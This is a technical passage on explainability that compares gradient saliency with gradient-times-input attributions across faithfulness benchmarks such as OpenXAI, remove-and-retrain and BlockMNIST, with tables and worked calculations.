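$$\text{infidelity} = E\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi - (S(x) - S(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I \cdot \Phi$ multiplies each amount by the corresponding score and adds up the results. Lower is better.

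The plain gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to one value. In a linear model, it also has the lowest infidelity when a value is set to zero, because the formula then predicts a fall of $x_i\Phi_i$ and the actual fall is $x_i g_i$. Gradient times input already includes the factor $x_i$, so the formula multiplies by the input a second time and predicts a fall of $x_i^2 g_i$.

The correction uses only a pixel's score to predict the fall from zeroing that pixel. The table compares the two rules for the bright and dark pixels when each pixel is altered half the time.

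| Alteration | Predicted fall | Gradient's infidelity | Product's infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one pixel by 0.1 | amount × score | 0 | 0.065 |
| Set one pixel to 0 | amount × score | 0 | 0.069 |
| Set one pixel to 0 | score alone | 6.485 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues describe the maps that minimise their formula as naturally local, and multiply them by the difference from the baseline to get global ones. A benchmark that puts every method's scores into the formula without correcting for this distinction penalises gradient times input for being a global map, regardless of what the network does.

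### Where the first-order argument fails

All of this assumes that the gradient at the original image also holds at the altered image. For $S = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 - 1.5) + 2x_2$ at (0.9, 0.9), the gradient is (3, 2) and the product is (2.7, 1.8), so both maps rank the first pixel higher. But setting the first pixel to zero lowers the logit by only 1.2, because the ReLU outputs zero once $x_1$ falls below 0.5. Setting the second to zero lowers it by 1.8. Gradient times input therefore ranks the pixels in the wrong order even though the test sets them to zero, which is the method's own baseline. Saturation causes the opposite error, because both maps put a pixel with a near-zero gradient at the bottom even if removing it would change the logit substantially.

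The better map can also depend on how many pixels are altered. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a handwritten zero by setting pixels to zero one after another, in the order each map ranked them. One map came from integrated gradients and the other from single-pixel occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much the output falls when that pixel alone is set to zero. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the occlusion order changed the output faster. After that, integrated gradients did better, probably because some pixels matter little alone but a lot as a group.

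Patch size matters for the same reason. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the occlusion maps focused on the main subject only if the squares were large. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little information because the neighbouring pixels remain, so they suggest removing square patches instead.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each image into 64 regions and argue that the best set of regions need not be the ones that look best individually. Small regions can also split up evidence that a larger region would keep together. In one example with a vision-language model, choosing the first regions jointly, rather than adding the best remaining region at each step, raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889. A map with one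 fixed score per pixel cannot fully represent these interactions between regions. Their baselines on photographs include plain gradient saliency but not gradient times input.

### Testing random groups of pixels

Ancona and colleagues turned their Sensitivity-n requirement into a measurement that doesn't depend on the order of removal. For a given group size $n$, they drew 100 random groups of inputs and set each group to zero. They then correlated each group's total score with the resulting fall in the output. Group sizes ran from one input to about 80% of all inputs, and the published curves average about 1,000 samples per dataset. The tests covered handwritten digits, small colour photographs, ImageNet and film reviews.

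On a small fully connected digit network with tanh units, an S-shaped alternative to ReLUs, gradient times input matched single-pixel occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. The slope at the image must therefore have been close to the average slope between zero and the pixel's value. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a contribution. Setting inputs to zero, as this test does, should suit gradient times input, so the failure on Inception suggests that the first-order estimate poorly predicts the effect of removing inputs in a deep ImageNet network.

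Ancona and colleagues did not test whether plain gradient saliency would have done better. They left it out because its absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

A calculation shows that the comparison would have been lopsided anyway. In a linear model, gradient times input predicts every group's effect exactly, so its correlation is 1. Suppose the gradients average zero and have nothing to do with the pixel values. Then the signed gradient's correlation, taken over all groups of a given size, is

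$$\frac{E[x]}{\sqrt{E[x^2]}}$$

whatever the size. For an image with 20% white pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, this is 0.2/0.447, or about 0.45. For a photograph with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 it is 0.87, and for standardised values that average zero it is 0. The absolute gradient gets 0 in all three cases if positive and negative gradients are equally common. Yet the gradient map is a perfect description of the model's sensitivities throughout.

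### OpenXAI adds noise, and the gradient wins

OpenXAI, the benchmark that provides most of the stability figures for the two maps, also measures faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues add random noise to the $k$ top-ranked inputs 100 times and average the absolute change in the predicted probability. They repeat this for every $k$ and report the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Continuous inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and all get noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so by the first-order argument, ranking them by absolute gradient is best.

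The table gives the scores for the neural networks. It also includes scores for OpenXAI's unmultiplied integrated gradients and for SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by switching inputs between their actual values and a baseline.

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient | Integrated gradients, not multiplied | Product | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.053 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
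| German Credit | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| HELOC | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Adult Income | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Framingham | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

The plain gradient does better than gradient times input on seven of the eight datasets, although the gap on the diabetes data is smaller than the standard errors. For logistic regression, it also does better on seven, and the two methods tie on German Credit.

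On most datasets the methods fall into two groups. Integrated gradients without the input factor scores about the same as the gradient, while SHAP scores about the same as gradient times input, although it is computed quite differently. The test seems mainly to separate sensitivity maps from contribution maps, and it is much less informative about which map within either group is better.

The effect is extreme on Adult Income, where gradient times input barely beats a random order. Capital gains are a likely cause. Most people have none, so the product gives that column a score of zero, which is correct relative to a baseline of zero. But adding noise to the column simulates a person who has capital gains, which can greatly change a prediction of high income.

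German Credit is the exception. Its 20 features become 60 columns once each category gets its own column, and OpenXAI flips discrete values instead of adding noise to them. Flipping a 1 to 0 removes a feature, which suits gradient times input, but some flips go from 0 to 1, so flipping can be only part of the explanation. SHAP also beats the gradient on this dataset, which fits the division into two groups.

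OpenXAI also reports another kind of faithfulness for logistic regression, agreement with a "ground truth" consisting of the model's coefficients $w_i$. The plain gradient is proportional to these coefficients by definition, so it gets a rank correlation of 1.000 on every dataset. Gradient times input gets 0.895 on the synthetic data, 0.291 on HELOC and −0.006 on Give Me Some Credit. If Agarwal and colleagues had used $w_i x_i$ as the ground truth, gradient times input would have scored 1.000 and the plain gradient would have scored lower.

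### Photographs with blurred and blacked-out patches

The clearest test of both maps on photographs is by Binder and colleagues, who replaced top-ranked patches (size 15) with blurred copies and recorded the class probability as the blurred area grew. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat both maps and did much better than integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues report the results as curves and don't rank the gradient against gradient times input in their discussion.

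Blurring was meant to keep the altered pictures closer to real photographs, but it also favors maps that follow edges, because it changes edges most. Guided backpropagation produces practically the same edge-like map when the network's weights are random, so its better result may partly reflect that this network, like most, relies on edges. The result still counts against both gradient maps, because neither matched a method that depends so little on what the network has learned.

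A method can score better when it resembles the test. The *FRInGe* benchmark measured insertion and deletion with blurred replacements, and the best of the ten existing methods it compared was BlurIG, a form of integrated gradients whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one. On Inception v3, BlurIG had a deletion area of 0.174, compared with 0.271 for ordinary integrated gradients. The paper gives the similarity between path and test as a plausible reason.

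The ten methods included SmoothGrad, which normally doesn't multiply by the input, and integrated gradients, which does. Both are related to the plain gradient and gradient times input, neither of which was among the ten.

| Network | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.178 |
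| Inception v3 | SmoothGrad | 0.690 | 0.206 |
| Inception v3 | Integrated gradients | 0.647 | 0.271 |

The map without the input factor did better in all four comparisons. This is mild evidence against multiplying by the input when the test uses blurring, and it is consistent with the first-order formula. But the two methods also average over different images, so the multiplication may not be the cause of the difference.

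A medical study shows most clearly how much the replacement value can matter. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four kinds of replacement. The first two were black and white, with standardised values of −10 and 10, which are outside the range of the test scans. The third was each image's own minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer, so it needs no replacement value.

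The study includes HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients by the values inside the network and so resembles gradient times input at a deeper layer. It doesn't include gradient times input itself or gradient saliency. Grad-CAM, an older method, averages the gradients before multiplying. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
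|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, HiResCAM appears no better than chance, and even the best methods barely beat it. With attention masking, HiResCAM is clearly better than chance, and the best methods are far better. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the extreme values of black patches disrupt the network regardless of which patches they cover. The same two methods rank highest in every column, but their order changes with the type of replacement.

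The first-order formula gives another reason to distrust such values. If the scan's values lie between −3 and 3, the difference $x_i - (-10)$ lies between 7 and 13, so the input's own value hardly affects the ranking and the signed gradient should score better. With white patches, the difference lies between −13 and −7, which reverses the sign of every predicted effect. However, the formula is least reliable for changes this large.

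Poolpol and colleagues name the size of the altered areas as another sensitive choice, though they didn't vary it.

### Retraining on what is left

An image with pixels removed is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network's output may fall because of that difference and not because the missing pixels were important. Remove-and-retrain, introduced by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, addresses this by training a new network on such images. If the new network is still accurate, the missing pixels weren't needed for the task.

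Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, report that plain gradients did no better than a random ranking in that experiment, but give no result for gradient times input. They then built a stricter version called DiffROAR. They train one network on images that keep only each image's top-ranked $k$% of values, with the rest set to zero, and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked $k$%. The score is the first network's test accuracy minus the second's, so it is positive if the top-ranked pixels are more useful and averages zero for a random ranking.

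The main experiments ranked pixels by the absolute plain gradient and did not include gradient times input. Results for ordinary networks were mixed:

- On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a small fully connected network had positive scores at every level.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of network did no better than a random ranking at most levels.
- On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ResNets had negative scores when less than 40% of the pixels remained, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones.

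This is strong evidence against treating the pixels with large gradients as the important parts of a photograph, but weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels.

Gradient times input might do well on DiffROAR just because one of its two factors is pixel brightness. A map that ranked pixels by brightness alone would get an excellent score on Fashion-MNIST without using the model at all. With black at zero, keeping the brightest fifth of the pixels leaves much of the garment, while keeping the darkest fifth usually leaves a blank picture, and a network trained on blank pictures can only guess. So here too, the right benchmark for gradient times input is noise multiplied by the image.

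### Pictures with a known answer

Shah and colleagues also made a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains an uninformative square pattern. The digit is on top in half the images. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction.

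In ordinary networks, the plain gradient highlighted both the block containing the digit and the block without it. Shah and colleagues call this problem feature leakage, because the map for one image marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

A simplified dataset with ten inputs makes this easier to see. In each example, one of the first five inputs is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. Shah and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer that classified every example correctly. Its gradient was equally large for all five inputs that could carry the signal, and the theory they develop for very wide networks predicts the same. If the third input carries the signal and $c$ is the common gradient, the maps are

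$$\text{gradient} = (c, c, c, c, c, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), \qquad \text{product} = (0, 0, c, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).$$

Shah and colleagues didn't compute gradient times input here, but it follows directly and picks out exactly the right input. This is the best case for multiplying by the input, because the gradient marks every place where a signal would affect the output, and multiplying keeps only the place where there is one.

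Even when the relevant pixels are known, which map identifies them better depends on whether zero means that no signal is present in that dataset. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative block contains white lines, so multiplying by the input would remove the leaked gradient from the black areas but not from the lines. In the experiment by Brocki and Chung, the black squares were the evidence, so multiplication erased the pixels that the network had to use. Gradient times input did better on the benchmark with synthetic sea-surface temperatures, but that benchmark defined the true contributions relative to zero.

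### Findings that survive a change of test

In OpenXAI, the plain gradient outperforms gradient times input for both logistic regression and small neural networks. This result covers essentially one kind of alteration, because discrete flips are a minor part of the test on most of the datasets. Binder and colleagues found that both maps perform worse than guided backpropagation, but they tested this only with blurred patches.

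Shah and colleagues' result about adversarial training has broader support. Gradient maps from networks trained on adversarially altered images scored much better on DiffROAR than those from ordinary networks on all four datasets. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the advantage was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Training against stronger alterations increased the score further. The pattern was similar when the researchers skipped the retraining, though less consistent between types of network. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit but not the other block.

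On the ten-input dataset, adversarial training concentrated the gradient on the one input that carried the signal. Multiplying the gradient by the input then does not change which input ranks first.
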